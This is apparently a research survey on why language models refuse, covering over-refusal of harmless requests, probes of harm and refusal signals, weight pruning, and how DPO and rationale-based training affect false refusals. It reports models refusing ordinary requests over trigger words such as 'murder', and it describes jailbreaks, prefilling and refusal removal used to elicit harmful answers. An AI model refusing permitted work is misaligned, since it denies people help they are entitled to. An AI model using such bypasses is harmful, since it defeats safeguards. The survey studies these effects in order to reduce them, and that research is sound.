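When models refused harmless requests, their activations at the end of the request tended to cluster with those for other harmless requests. In those cases, the model seems to have represented the request as harmless and refused it anyway. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* similarly reports that falsely refused requests overlapped with answered ones in a plot of activations.

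In one example, Mishra and colleagues asked models for four synonyms for "happy" that the user could "murder" in the opening paragraph of an essay. Gemma-3-12B refused and called the request to "murder" the words concerning. They then applied Latent Guard, a detector from Zhao's team that compares a request's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless requests. It did not flag the request at its last word but flagged it just before the reply. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern when asked for a three-step plan to "assassinate procrastination". It declined, then offered a plan to overcome procrastination.

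These cases suggest that a trigger word such as "murder" could raise the chance of refusal directly, without first making the model represent the request as harmful. Behaviour alone would not reveal this. Training on refusal pairs could plausibly create such a route, because the loss rewards refusal and has no term for recognising harm. Other false refusals may start from a mistaken judgement that the request is harmful. In 6 of Mishra's 15 models, mostly ones that refuse a lot, the harm reading at the end of the request partly tracked which harmless requests that model would refuse.

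Zhao and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in some jailbreaks, which weakened the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed strong. They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harm signal. Wang's reasoning model showed a comparable mismatch in plain text when it gave its own draft a safety score of 0.0 and then produced it. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that when a model writes out its reasoning first, refusal depends on that text as well as on the activations.

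### Different signals for different harms

A model with one general signal for harm could refuse many bad requests without distinguishing why they are bad. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more alike. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) fitted probes for narrower kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that their directions share a dominant one. Steering along this shared direction almost eliminated harmful answers on a jailbreak dataset and made the model slightly less useful.

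*Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory report on work by Bryan Maruyama and Daniele Pace, traces these signals through training. Maruyama and Pace compared 39 saved versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the research institute AI2, and computed a direction for each of seven categories of harm. The directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs stayed fairly close together throughout. Privacy stayed apart from them, with hate speech and discrimination in between. The largest single shift came with SFT, which also moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to general harm. This arrangement largely persisted through DPO.

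A model would need a separate privacy signal to treat hacking a neighbour's wifi as wrong for its own reason, but that signal is not enough. The direction could track passwords and home addresses as topics without encoding whether the neighbour had agreed. Part of the arrangement was also present before training, so some of it must reflect vocabulary or sentence structure in the test data.

Maruyama and Pace also steered the finished model. Steering it towards harm sharply increased refusals, sometimes to nearly every request, but steering it away from harm reduced them only modestly. Harm therefore seems to be one of several inputs to refusal, and the others could include surface triggers.

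### Removing the ability to give harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Hadas Orgad and colleagues asked which weights a model needs to write a harmful answer. They first disabled refusal in each model to obtain such answers, then gave every weight W a score:

score = W × ∂L/∂W, with L = −log p(harmful answer | request)

Setting a weight to zero changes the loss L by roughly minus this score, so removing a weight with a strongly negative score would make the harmful answer less probable. The researchers spared any weight that also mattered for ordinary instructions and set the rest of the top-ranked weights to zero. They removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

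The table shows how this affected two chat models. In every test, the researchers supplied the first few words of the reply, a technique called prefilling, to get past refusal.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after | Qwen2.5-14B, before | Qwen2.5-14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
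| Harmless requests called harmless | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

Removing the weights that support harmful answers left the models almost unable to write such answers, but they could still recognise harm and explain it fairly well. Removing random weights of similar size had essentially no effect. Weights identified using one category, such as malware, also supported harmful answers in unrelated categories such as hate speech, so they are more general than the category-specific signals for recognising harm.

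Pruning made the models worse at recognising harm, particularly Llama, which then called almost a third of harmless requests harmful. Without prefilling, the pruned models also refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful. Llama's refusals of harmless questions about financial advice rose from 2% to 70%. These side effects would make pruning a poor practical safety measure, but the results show that writing harmful text and recognising harm depend on largely different weights.

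Refusal is harder to separate from the ability to explain harm. After the researchers removed refusal from Qwen with an older, more aggressive method, its explanation score fell to 2.4. In its explanations, a request to pirate software was harmful because "pirate software" might refer to games about pirates, and a botnet was objectionable partly because building one is expensive. The gentler method, which removed about 1/2,600 as many weights, lowered the score only to 3.7. Either some weights serve both refusal and the explanation of harm, or removing more weights did more damage.

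### What changed between SFT and DPO

Orgad and colleagues also tested when in training harmful answers become separable in this way, using versions of OLMo 3 7B saved after successive stages. For each version, they measured how far pruning could reduce harmful answers without lowering the score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, by more than 10 percentage points. For the chat versions, they also measured this reduction after removing the weights behind refusal.

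| Version | Reduction, refusal intact | Reduction, refusal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained base | 47.1% | not tested |
| After mid-training | 54.7% | not tested |
| After long-context training | 77.6% | not tested |
| After SFT | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| After DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

Pruning seemed to work well on the SFT version, but largely because it raised the refusal rate from 46% to 96%. Without refusal, the reduction in harmful answers shrank to 38.5%, whereas in the DPO version it hardly shrank. The two versions also differed under other limits on the loss of general knowledge. With a limit of 5 points, the reductions were 38.5% after SFT and 83.1% after DPO, and with a limit of 20 points, they were 55.1% and 97.9%.

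After DPO, the model's ability to write harmful answers depended on a small set of weights that ordinary tasks mostly did not need, even when the model could not refuse. This is evidence that preference training can change more than the cues that trigger a refusal. DPO may have this effect because, unlike SFT, it acts directly on harmful text if the rejected answers contain any.

DPO came after SFT, so the DPO version had also had more training. The researchers write that only a more controlled experiment could show whether DPO or something else produced the change. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of refusal pairs from that of the rest of the DPO data. Ordinary instruction training does not seem to be enough, since Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, reached only 39.7% on the same test with refusal removed.

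The change also concerns how the model writes harmful answers, so it is weak evidence about why the model refuses a request. Maruyama and Pace found that, in the same model, the directions for harmful requests shifted most during SFT and changed little during DPO. Together, the two studies suggest that DPO changed what OLMo could easily write more than it changed what OLMo recognised as harmful. A model could change in this way and still refuse because of a surface trigger.

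### Small shifts across the network

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, a more detailed study of DPO, seems at first to point the other way. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained four models on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. Like the pairs Li, Yong and Bach used, these were not refusal pairs. According to an earlier explanation, DPO works mainly by reducing the activity of a few "toxic neurons", which promote insults and swear words.

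To test this, Yang and colleagues took each model before DPO and set the activity of its toxic neurons to their post-DPO levels. If those neurons explained the effect, toxicity should have fallen about as much as it does with full DPO training. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, but changing the 256 most toxic neurons lowered it only to 0.488. Across the four models, toxic neurons accounted for 2.5% to 24% of the reduction. The 36 neurons that Li, Yong and Bach identified in mGPT may therefore be a poor guide to how DPO works in other models.

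Most of DPO's effect on toxicity came from tiny changes spread over the whole network. Each neuron's output weights kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their values before DPO. A little over half the neurons moved the model away from toxicity and the rest moved it towards it, so the improvement was the net effect. Copying the post-DPO activity of all the neurons that helped reproduced most of DPO's effect in Llama and Gemma and exceeded it in GPT-2 and Mistral.

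Changes this small are unlikely to have erased what the models learned about toxic language in pre-training. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that DPO bypasses the ability to produce toxic text and that steering can bring it back.

Both findings can be true, because the two teams measured different things. Yang's team measured how far each part of the network moved during training, and Orgad's team measured how much harmful text depends on particular weights after training. Many small shifts could weaken most of the routes to a harmful answer and leave the model dependent on the few that remain. The crucial weights were few but not all in one place. When the researchers pruned only those within a single quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers, harmful answers stayed about as common as before, whichever quarter they tried. Refusal was much more concentrated,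 and could be removed from five to seven neighbouring layers in each of three models.

Neither study shows that the underlying knowledge is gone. When Orgad's team fine-tuned the pruned models on just 30 harmful examples, the models regained much of their ability to write harmful answers, though some of the new answers had the right format but no usable content. The studies also differ in models, data and the amount of earlier training. A direct test would apply both methods to one model before and after DPO on refusal pairs.

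### Whether harm probes learn trigger words

Much of the evidence that models recognise harm comes from probes, which, like other classifiers, can learn trigger words from their labelled examples. If a probe does this, its score is weak evidence that the model represents anything more than those words.

Maruyama and Pace found that their directions separated harmful from harmless requests very well even in the first saved version of OLMo 3, before it had learned anything. Different words produce different activations even in a random network, so a probe can separate the requests without the network representing harm. When harmful requests were compared with harmless versions that kept the same structure, the directions did about as well as chance in the untrained network and better in later versions. From SFT onwards, they also worked well on requests rewritten in new vocabulary. The trained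 model therefore represented something beyond the original wording, but the first test could not have shown this.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports that a linear direction could separate harmful from harmless requests in 12 models, including some that had never had chat training and others whose refusals had been removed. Such a signal can evidently exist without refusal training, but here too it could partly reflect differences in wording.

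In October 2026, Mishra and colleagues ran the most thorough test. They collected 2,248 requests with misleading wording. Some were harmful requests written in slang, wrapped in jailbreaks or given a respectable excuse, and others were harmless requests with violent words or jailbreak wrapping. Probes and word-based classifiers were all almost perfect on ordinary requests. On the misleading ones, Latent Guard, reading the end of the request, ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used only words and two-word phrases did so 75% of the time. Latent Guard had been trained on far fewer examples, but it still reached only 65% when trained on the same 2,000 per class as the classifier.

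A better linear probe, trained on the 2,000 examples per class, improved the result to 81%. A classifier that used a general-purpose summary of each sentence's meaning, without using the model's activations, reached about the same level, 79%. So the probe picked up more than single words, but mostly things that another program could learn from the text alone. Its one clear advantage was on harmful requests with a persuasive excuse, where it did better than the sentence classifier in all 15 models.

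The team also checked whether each reading followed the request or the model's own decision to refuse. For two models A and B, they took only the requests that one refused and the other answered. Let π_A be the chance that A's score is higher on a request A refused than on one A answered, and define π_B in the same way for B. Then

Π = π_A + π_B − 1

Π is zero if the score for each request is the same in both models, because any advantage in predicting A's refusals is then an equal disadvantage in predicting B's. It is positive if the score follows each model's own decision. Latent Guard's median Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply, compared with 0.45 for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal. This supports Zhao's claim that the two positions carry different signals, though the signal at the end of the request seems to reflect mostly wording.

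Latent Guard detected harm better just before the reply than at the end of the request. With the same number of false alarms, it caught 44% of the reworded harmful requests at the later position and 23% at the earlier one, while the models themselves refused 32%. But the later reading largely reflects the model's decision to refuse, so it cannot independently check that decision. Part of its advantage also came from refusals that a keyword search had missed. Of the 135 replies that the search had counted as answers to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help.

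Mishra and colleagues cite two other studies in which probes failed on new data. The probes in a 2025 study by Wang, Wei, Liu and Chen had learned trigger words and performed far worse outside their training data. Those in a 2026 study by Schwarz ranked harmful requests above harmless ones on the same topic only 59% to 69% of the time.

These failures weaken some of Zhao's findings more than others. A probe that reacts to alarming words should wrongly flag harmless requests that contain them. That reaction is unlikely to explain why a probe does not flag a request that the model refuses, as with Gemma and the synonyms. The failures cast more doubt on the claim that models recognise the harm in jailbreaks they answer, because the probe may be reacting to harmful words that remain in the jailbreak. When harmful and harmless requests had the same jailbreak wrapping, Latent Guard at its published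 threshold did little better than chance at telling them apart. The models may still have recognised the harm, since Mishra's team tested only simple probes at two positions.

### Tying refusal to recognised harm

If a model can represent harm without refusing, one remedy is to link the two signals in training. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions in both the request and the reply, and reports better safety without a loss of general abilities. Unlike DPO on refusal pairs, this method acts on internal representations as well as on the choice of answer.

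Coupling refusal to the harmfulness direction can make refusal more sensitive to reasons only to the extent that the direction tracks those reasons. If it partly tracks alarming words, a stronger link would make refusal depend more on those words. Llama-3-8B answered the question about synonyms for "murder", even though Latent Guard flagged it as harmful at the last word. There, the weak link between the harmfulness and refusal signals may have prevented a false refusal.

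## Training on the explanation instead of the refusal phrase

A simpler remedy is to rewrite the answers the model learns from, without changing its internals. Most written refusals combine a stock phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", with an explanation of what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim separated the two and measured what models learn from each. They used supervised fine-tuning, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with refusal preference pairs.

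### Splitting a refusal in two

Kim and Kim took 256 harmful requests with safe answers from a public dataset. In a sample of that size, 222 answers already opened with a refusal and then explained it. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrote the answers as one refusal phrase followed by at least two sentences of rationale. It then made variants that dropped the phrase, dropped the rationale or moved the phrase, keeping the original wording where possible. Kim and Kim mixed each variant with 1,024 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and fine-tuned four base models with no earlier chat training on each mixture.

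Two more variants differed in how closely the rationale fits the request. For a request about making counterfeit money, the specific version begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal", and the generic one begins "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal".

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The XSTest and OKTest columns show how often the models comply with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so higher is better. The MaliciousInstruct columns show how often the models comply with harmful prompts.

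| Safety answers in training | Llama, XSTest | Llama, OKTest | Llama, MaliciousInstruct | Mistral, XSTest | Mistral, OKTest | Mistral, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase only | 48% | 44% | 2% | 56% | 53% | 1% |
| Phrase, then rationale | 39% | 41% | 2% | 49% | 55% | 0% |
| Rationale, then phrase | 60% | 54% | 4% | 60% | 60% | 2% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 60% | 6% | 75% | 77% | 6% |
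| Rationale only, generic | 66% | 60% | 2% | 69% | 79% | 3% |
| Rationale only, naming the act | 80% | 72% | 5% | 83% | 85% | 8% |

Removing the refusal phrase raised Llama's compliance with harmless XSTest requests from 39% to 71%, and naming the requested act raised it to 80%. Adding a rationale after the phrase did not reduce false refusals at this scale, which fits the earlier point that the opening words largely determine the answer. It helped more with larger datasets. With 2,048 safety examples, Llama's XSTest compliance was 16% after training on the phrase alone, 35% on both, and 70% on the rationale alone.

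Length does not explain the gap. When the researchers cut each rationale to its first sentence, about the length of a refusal phrase, Llama still answered 74% of the XSTest requests. The gap also persisted in much larger models. Dropping the phrase raised compliance from 50% to 75% in Llama-3.1-70B and from 42% to 79% in Qwen2.5-72B.

The same contrast appeared without training. Kim and Kim gave the base Llama-3.1-8B a prompt with five example exchanges, three of them about harmful requests. The model answered 52% of the XSTest requests when the example refusals had both a refusal phrase and a rationale, and 81% when they had only a rationale. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the SFT loss, which is a modest reason to expect a similar effect from other training methods.

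### Apologies, judges and harder attacks

Some of the improvement may come from fewer disclaimers rather than more help. For harmless requests, the judge model counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any disclaimer, even if the answer went on to help. One such answer, to a question about shooting a goal in football, apologised for having no physical abilities and then gave tips on technique. A model trained to open with an apology will probably write more answers like this.

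The share of the 32-point gap that comes from such answers is unknown. Human raters agreed well with the judge, but they rated only the outputs of the model trained on rationales. That model's XSTest score rose from 71% to 81% under a looser standard, but there is no matching figure for the model trained on both parts.

The loss in safety looks small. MaliciousInstruct has 100 requests, so Llama's rise from 2% to 6% means four more harmful answers. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the rates were 0% with both parts, 2% with the rationale alone and 1% with the act named.

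Kim and Kim also ran four harder benchmarks, including HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Average harmful compliance was 20% for Llama trained on rationales alone and 21% for Llama trained on both the rationale and the refusal phrase. For Mistral, the figures were 15% and 16%. Training on the phrase alone gave higher rates, 25% for Llama and 27% for Mistral, so the rationale seems to contribute more to robustness than the phrase does. The variant that names the act has no results on these benchmarks. This gap matters because that variant had the lowest false refusal rate and, in Mistral, the highest harmful compliance on MaliciousInstruct.

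Methods other than dropping the refusal phrase can produce these results. Meta's finished Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 85% of the XSTest requests and complied with 4% of the MaliciousInstruct requests, after much broader training that Meta has not fully disclosed.

### Attaching the phrase to one word

Kim and Kim tested whether the refusal phrase can turn a particular word into a trigger. They made one version of the training data for each of five words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot). In the "shoot" version, the refusal phrase appeared only in the answers to the roughly 51 harmful requests containing "shoot", and every other safety answer had only its rationale. They tested each model on 50 harmless requests per word. The last column below averages the results from the four versions that paired the phrase with a different word.

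| Word in the harmless request | Llama's compliance, no phrase in training | Phrase attached to this word | Phrase attached to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% | 83% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% | 82.5% |
| Money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% | 65.5% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% | 88.5% |

Attaching the phrase to "shoot" lowered compliance with harmless "shoot" requests from 88% to 72% and had little effect on most other requests. The exception was "money" requests, where compliance fell to 42% whichever other word had the phrase, so most of that drop doesn't depend on which word had it. Individual results are also noisy, since one request changes a compliance rate by two percentage points and the drop for "kill" amounts to three requests.

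The evidence is stronger across all four models. The version with the phrase attached to the tested word had the lowest compliance in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and word, and tied for lowest in the other two. Averaged over the words, its compliance was 8 to 15 points lower than when the phrase was attached to a different word.

This is strong evidence that training can create a trigger, because only the placement of the refusal phrase changed while the requests and rationales stayed the same. A model that had learned to associate the refusal phrase with harm from shooting would have no reason to refuse advice on shooting a photo.

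But the design also encouraged the models to rely on the word. All 256 safety requests were harmful and only a fifth were paired with the phrase, so the word could predict where the phrase would appear but harm could not. In ordinary refusal data, the phrase goes with nearly every harmful request, and harm predicts it at least as well as any word does. The experiment shows that models can learn such a trigger from about 51 examples, but it is weaker evidence of how often they prefer the trigger when harm would predict the phrase equally well.

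In a second analysis, Kim and Kim tested which words in a request influence the answer. They blanked out one word at a time, measured how much the model's uncertainty about its first output token changed, and then sorted 79 XSTest cases by hand. Meaningful words had the main influence in 98.7% of cases for the model trained on rationales and 8.8% for the model trained on both parts. In the model trained on both parts, risky words such as "kill" dominated 48 of the 79 cases and words with little content dominated 24.

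These percentages probably overstate the difference in how the two models decide. An answer without a stock phrase often begins with its subject, as in "Blowing up a balloon", so the content of the request affects the first token whether or not it affects the decision to help. When a model nearly always starts with "I'm sorry", content words can have little effect on that token. The change in the probability of refusing would be a better measure of how the models decide than uncertainty about one token.

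### Any fixed opening may do the damage

One control complicates the natural conclusion that refusal wording teaches triggers. Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of the rationales, where the refusal phrase had been. False refusal rose almost as much as with the refusal phrase, even though the new words express no refusal. They also replaced the original refusal phrases with 15 differently worded ones. The table shows compliance with harmless XSTest requests.

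| Model | Refusal phrase and rationale | "Thank you for asking!" and rationale | 15 varied phrases and rationale | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 44% | 55% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% | 55% | 63% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44% | 51% | 44% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 54% | 43% | 65% |

In Llama, the polite opening caused 27 points of damage, compared with 32 for the refusal phrase. It also caused over two-thirds as much damage as the refusal phrase in Mistral and Gemma, but only about two-fifths as much in Qwen, so the refusal wording may have an additional effect in that model.

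One test question was how to fix a cracked pipe. The model trained with the polite opening thanked the user, warned that working with pipes can be dangerous and recommended a plumber. The model trained on rationales alone suggested epoxy putty. The first model had probably learned to associate the opening with safety answers. It writes the opening before anything about pipes, and a warning is then the most probable continuation.

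If that is right, false refusal depends on how well the opening separates safety answers from ordinary ones. Varying the phrase should then help somewhat, as it did in Llama and Mistral but not in Gemma. This may also explain part of the benefit of naming the act. The generic rationales that Kim and Kim quote begin with nearly identical words about "this kind of behavior", whereas specific rationales have to begin differently for each request. A useful control would put "Thank you for asking!" in front of the ordinary answers too. The opening would then no longer identify a safety answer, and false refusal should fall.

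Putting an explanation before a standard refusal can make a model less likely to refuse harmless requests. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this format in *Think Before Refusal*, using supervised fine-tuning to train 15 base models on 200 harmful requests and 1,800 ordinary ones. When GPT-4 wrote the explanations, Llama-2-70B's compliance with harmless XSTest requests rose from 64% to 96%, while its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 0% on one test and 1% on another.

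Si and colleagues also had each base model write its own explanations, using examples that only restated a request and began "This query asks for". Those explanations helped too, though less than GPT-4's. The opening is formulaic, but the content of the request follows immediately. Some of the benefit that looks like learning from reasons may therefore come from stating what the user wants before deciding how to respond.

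Liu, Zhou and colleagues (*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, 2026) also blame repetitive answers for false refusals. When they used supervised fine-tuning on a small Llama model, the false refusal rate rose from 63% to 84% as the share of safety data grew from zero to 40%. This is weak support for their claim because they varied the amount of safety data, not its repetitiveness. The 63% rate with no safety data is also hard to explain.

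### How well explained refusals last

Developers often fine-tune a finished model for a new task, which tends to weaken its refusals even if the new data are harmless. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* tests whether refusals weaken less in models trained on answers that analyse the harm than in models trained on plain refusals.

In the SFT experiments, the researchers asked a chat model to analyse how and why each request was harmful and to respond accordingly. Two of the three chat models refused so often that the researchers first had to weaken their safety training. This cut the share of the Llama model's answers that opened with a conventional refusal from 94% to 0.2%. The researchers then trained base models on 1,000 harmful requests, paired with either these answers or fixed refusals, plus 9,000 ordinary instructions. The later fine-tuning used 10,000 harmless instructions.

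The DPO experiments started from three instruction-tuned models. The comparison group trained on the existing preference pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF. For the other group, the researchers sampled 50 answers per request from the model itself and chose one that a reward model and a cost model rated both helpful and safe. The table shows harmful compliance on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, before and after the later fine-tuning. In the table, "New answers" refers to the analyses of harm in the SFT rows and the selected samples in the DPO rows.

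| Training and model | Comparison answers, before | Comparison answers, after | New answers, before | New answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| SFT, Mistral-7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| SFT, Llama-3-8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |
| DPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.1% | 75.4% | 0.2% | 71.3% |
| DPO, Alpaca-7B | 66.3% | 86.8% | 58.1% | 84.4% |
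| DPO, Vicuna-7B | 7.6% | 48.5% | 3.5% | 45.8% |

Models trained with SFT on analyses of harm ended 16 to 19 points safer than those trained on fixed refusals, but much of that gap was there at the start. In Llama, harmful compliance rose by 26 points with the analyses and 38 with fixed refusals. The two rises were similar in Mistral, and in Qwen the rise was slightly larger with the analyses. The advantage of the analyses is clearer in a separate test with later training on maths problems, where the refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 68% to 34% for the Llama model trained on analyses and from 61% to 16% for the one trained on fixed refusals. All of these models still became much less safe.

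The DPO differences are much smaller. Final harmful compliance was 2 to 4 points lower with the new pairs, and the rise during later fine-tuning was smaller in only one model, Mistral. The selection rule also did not check for explanations of harm. In a separate comparison on Alpaca-7B, a safe answer picked at random from the same samples did about as well as the selected one, with harmful compliance of 61% for both after later fine-tuning. The DPO results therefore provide little evidence about whether explanations make refusals last.

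Even in the SFT arm, the analyses differed from fixed refusals in length, variety and content. The researchers made a partial attempt to separate these factors by measuring the gradients from different answers to the same four requests. A fixed refusal produced a gradient of size 59, one explanation reused for every request produced 26, and answers written for each request produced 7. Reusing an explanation evidently differs from fitting one to each request, but the test involved no training.

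One of the study's results conflicts with those of Kim and Kim. The Llama model trained on analyses refused 9.6% of XSTest's harmless requests, and the one trained on fixed refusals refused 9.2%. Both were trained on nine ordinary instructions for each harmful one, compared with four in Kim and Kim's data, and both refused only about 76% of XSTest's unsafe requests. False refusal was already so low that training on better answers could do little to reduce it. The classifier in this study was also more likely to count a cautious attempt to help as compliance.

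### The same change in a refusal pair

The missing experiment would keep the harmful requests and the rejected answers fixed and vary only the chosen answer. One group of models would train on the stock refusal phrase alone, one on the phrase and rationale, one on the rationale alone, and one on the rationale after "Thank you for asking!". All would start from a model whose ordinary instruction training included no refusals, since earlier SFT could already have taught the phrase. Every group would also need the same pairs in which a helpful answer to a harmless request is preferred.

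Existing comparisons change too much at once. The *Index SLM Technical Report* compared human refusals with ones the model wrote itself. *More is Less* varied which model wrote the chosen answers, and safety was worse where chosen and rejected answers were easier to tell apart. One writer should therefore produce every version of the chosen answer, and researchers should check how easily a simple classifier can tell chosen from rejected answers in each group. One starting point could be the 4,410 pairs from *MCP Safety Training* (2025), which trains models to refuse disguised attacks on the tools they use. The chosen answer in every pair is the same refusal message.

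DPO also allows a control that SFT does not. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers share an opening p and continue with r⁺ and r⁻. Then

log π(p r⁺|x) − log π(p r⁻|x) = log π(r⁺|x, p) − log π(r⁻|x, p)

When the chosen and rejected answers share an opening, its probability cancels in the comparison between them, for both the trained model and the reference model, so training puts no direct pressure on the opening. If "Thank you for asking!" raises the false refusal rate when only the chosen answers contain it, but not when both do, the cause is that the phrase distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones.

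| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The rationale alone reduces false refusal, and a polite opening on the chosen answer brings it back | Fixed openings teach triggers under DPO as well, whatever they say |
| The rationale alone reduces false refusal, and the polite opening does no harm | Refusal wording itself is the problem in preference pairs |
| Every version gives the same false refusal | The contrast with the rejected answer matters more than how the refusal is written, and the SFT result does not carry over |
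| The rationale alone reduces false refusal but raises harmful compliance to match | The model has become less willing to refuse in general, and no better at telling requests apart |

The third result is a serious possibility because, even without a stock phrase, the chosen answer still opens differently from "Sure thing", so DPO can separate the two within a few words and then learn little from the rest. There is also some evidence that DPO affects false refusal differently from SFT. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), adding DPO after SFT lowered false refusal in Hausa to 11%, close to the base model's rate, while the model still refused every harmful test prompt. But 94% to 95% of its refusals were poorly written. If the experiment scored only the decision to refuse, it would miss this kind of damage to the explanations.

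Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones would also be too easy a test of whether the rationale had taught a reason. A harder test would train one group of models on rationales saying that hacking a neighbour's wifi is wrong because the neighbour has not agreed, and another on rationales saying only that it is illegal. The researchers would then ask both groups for the same hack with the neighbour's permission. If the first group answered more often than the second, and both still refused when permission was missing, the difference would have to come from the reason in the chosen answer.

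## Preference losses that include reasons

Ordinary DPO does not reward a rationale in the chosen answer separately from the rest of the answer, so several groups have changed the training to do this.

### Adding an explanation to the loss

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, attach a rationale e to each preference pair. A language model writes it after seeing both answers and being told which one won. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of observing both the preference and the rationale is

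P(y⁺ beats y⁻, e | x) = P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) × P(e | x, y⁺ beats y⁻)

DPO already models the first factor. For the second, the researchers ask the model in training to explain why y⁺ is better, and use the probability that it gives to e. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, which gives the rationale-DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(m) − γ log π(e | x, y⁺ beats y⁻)

Here m is the usual DPO margin and γ sets the weight of the explanation. The chain rule gives γ = 1, but the researchers leave it adjustable.

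The added term amounts to SFT on a second task, explaining a choice somebody has already made. The model never performs this task in ordinary use, because a user's request comes without a pair of answers or a label. Nothing in the loss makes the refusal depend on the explanation. A model could refuse because of the words "blow up" and separately learn to explain why blowing up a house is wrong. It might learn to explain this without assessing the request, since the refusal in the pair often states the objection.

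In the two-feature example, the new term contains neither the harm weight nor the trigger weight, so the trigger still has nine times as much influence as harm. But a real network uses many of the same parameters for refusing and for explaining. Training it to explain harm could make harm a more prominent feature inside the model, and refusal might then rely on that feature more.

### What the theory assumes

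Just and colleagues also argue from information theory that rationales reduce the amount of data a model needs. Let Z be the label that records which answer won, S the request with its two answers, E the rationale and θ the trained model. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much A reveals about B, and the entropy H(A|B) measures how uncertain A remains once B is known. What the model has learned from the data splits into three parts:

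I(θ; S, E, Z) = I(θ; Z) + I(θ; E | Z) + I(θ; S | Z, E)

The argument needs two conditions. The rationale must predict the label well and contain little else, so that H(Z|E) is small and H(E|Z) is at most η. The model must also learn almost nothing from the request and answers beyond what the label and rationale contain, so that the last part is at most δ. The gap between the model's error on its training examples and on new ones then obeys

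gap with rationales ≤ √((2s²/n)(I(θ; Z) + η + δ))

gap without rationales ≤ √((2s²/n)(I(θ; Z) + I(θ; S | Z)))

where n is the number of examples and s limits how widely the loss varies. If η + δ is smaller than I(θ; S | Z), rationales give the tighter bound. A tighter upper bound does not guarantee a smaller gap, though one would expect the two to go together.

The first condition suits refusals poorly. Z is a single bit, so H(E|Z) is small only if knowing which answer won nearly determines the text of the rationale. That would be true if every refusal pair used "This request is harmful", but not if one rationale cited a neighbour's consent and the next a forged signature. The bound would treat that difference as irrelevant information, so it favours generic reasons, which are the least useful for reason-sensitive refusal. In the experiments, models learned faster from general rationales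 about clarity or conciseness than from detailed ones about the particular answers, which is consistent with the bound.

The theorem also describes a model that receives the rationale as an input and predicts the preference, whereas rationale-DPO trains a model to predict the rationale given the preference. The theorem covers only new examples from the same source as the training data, and a shortcut would still work on those.

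### Better answers from fewer pairs

The experiments used two general preference datasets, Orca and UltraFeedback, neither of which consists of refusal pairs. Mistral-7B-Instruct generated the rationales for its own training, and GPT-4o judged the results. On Orca, ordinary DPO levelled off at a win rate of about 60% against the SFT model after 9,000 pairs. Rationale-DPO reached that rate with 3,000 pairs and later passed 66%. It saves less computation than preference labels, because each pair also includes a rationale.

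Rationale-DPO also produced much shorter answers than DPO, with average length falling from 2,021 to 364 on Orca and from 2,066 to 1,299 on UltraFeedback. In Orca the chosen answers were already shorter than the rejected ones, so DPO's long answers did not simply reflect a preference for length in the data. Just and colleagues observed that answers became shorter when the rationales mentioned conciseness. The stated reason may have changed the model's behaviour, although the model may also have imitated the length of the rationales.

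To test whether the content of the rationales matters, the researchers trained one model on rationales shuffled between pairs. It won less than 1% of comparisons with a model trained on the originals. Ordinary DPO without rationales does far better than that, so the model didn't just fail to learn from the mismatched text, which probably damaged its writing in general. Reversing the meaning of the rationales is a more informative test because the text stays on topic. The model trained on reversed rationales won 10% of comparisons, and the model trained on the originals won 87%. The explanations therefore affect the answers through the shared parameters, but whether they would affect a decision to refuse is untested.

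### Weighting the reasoning and the answer

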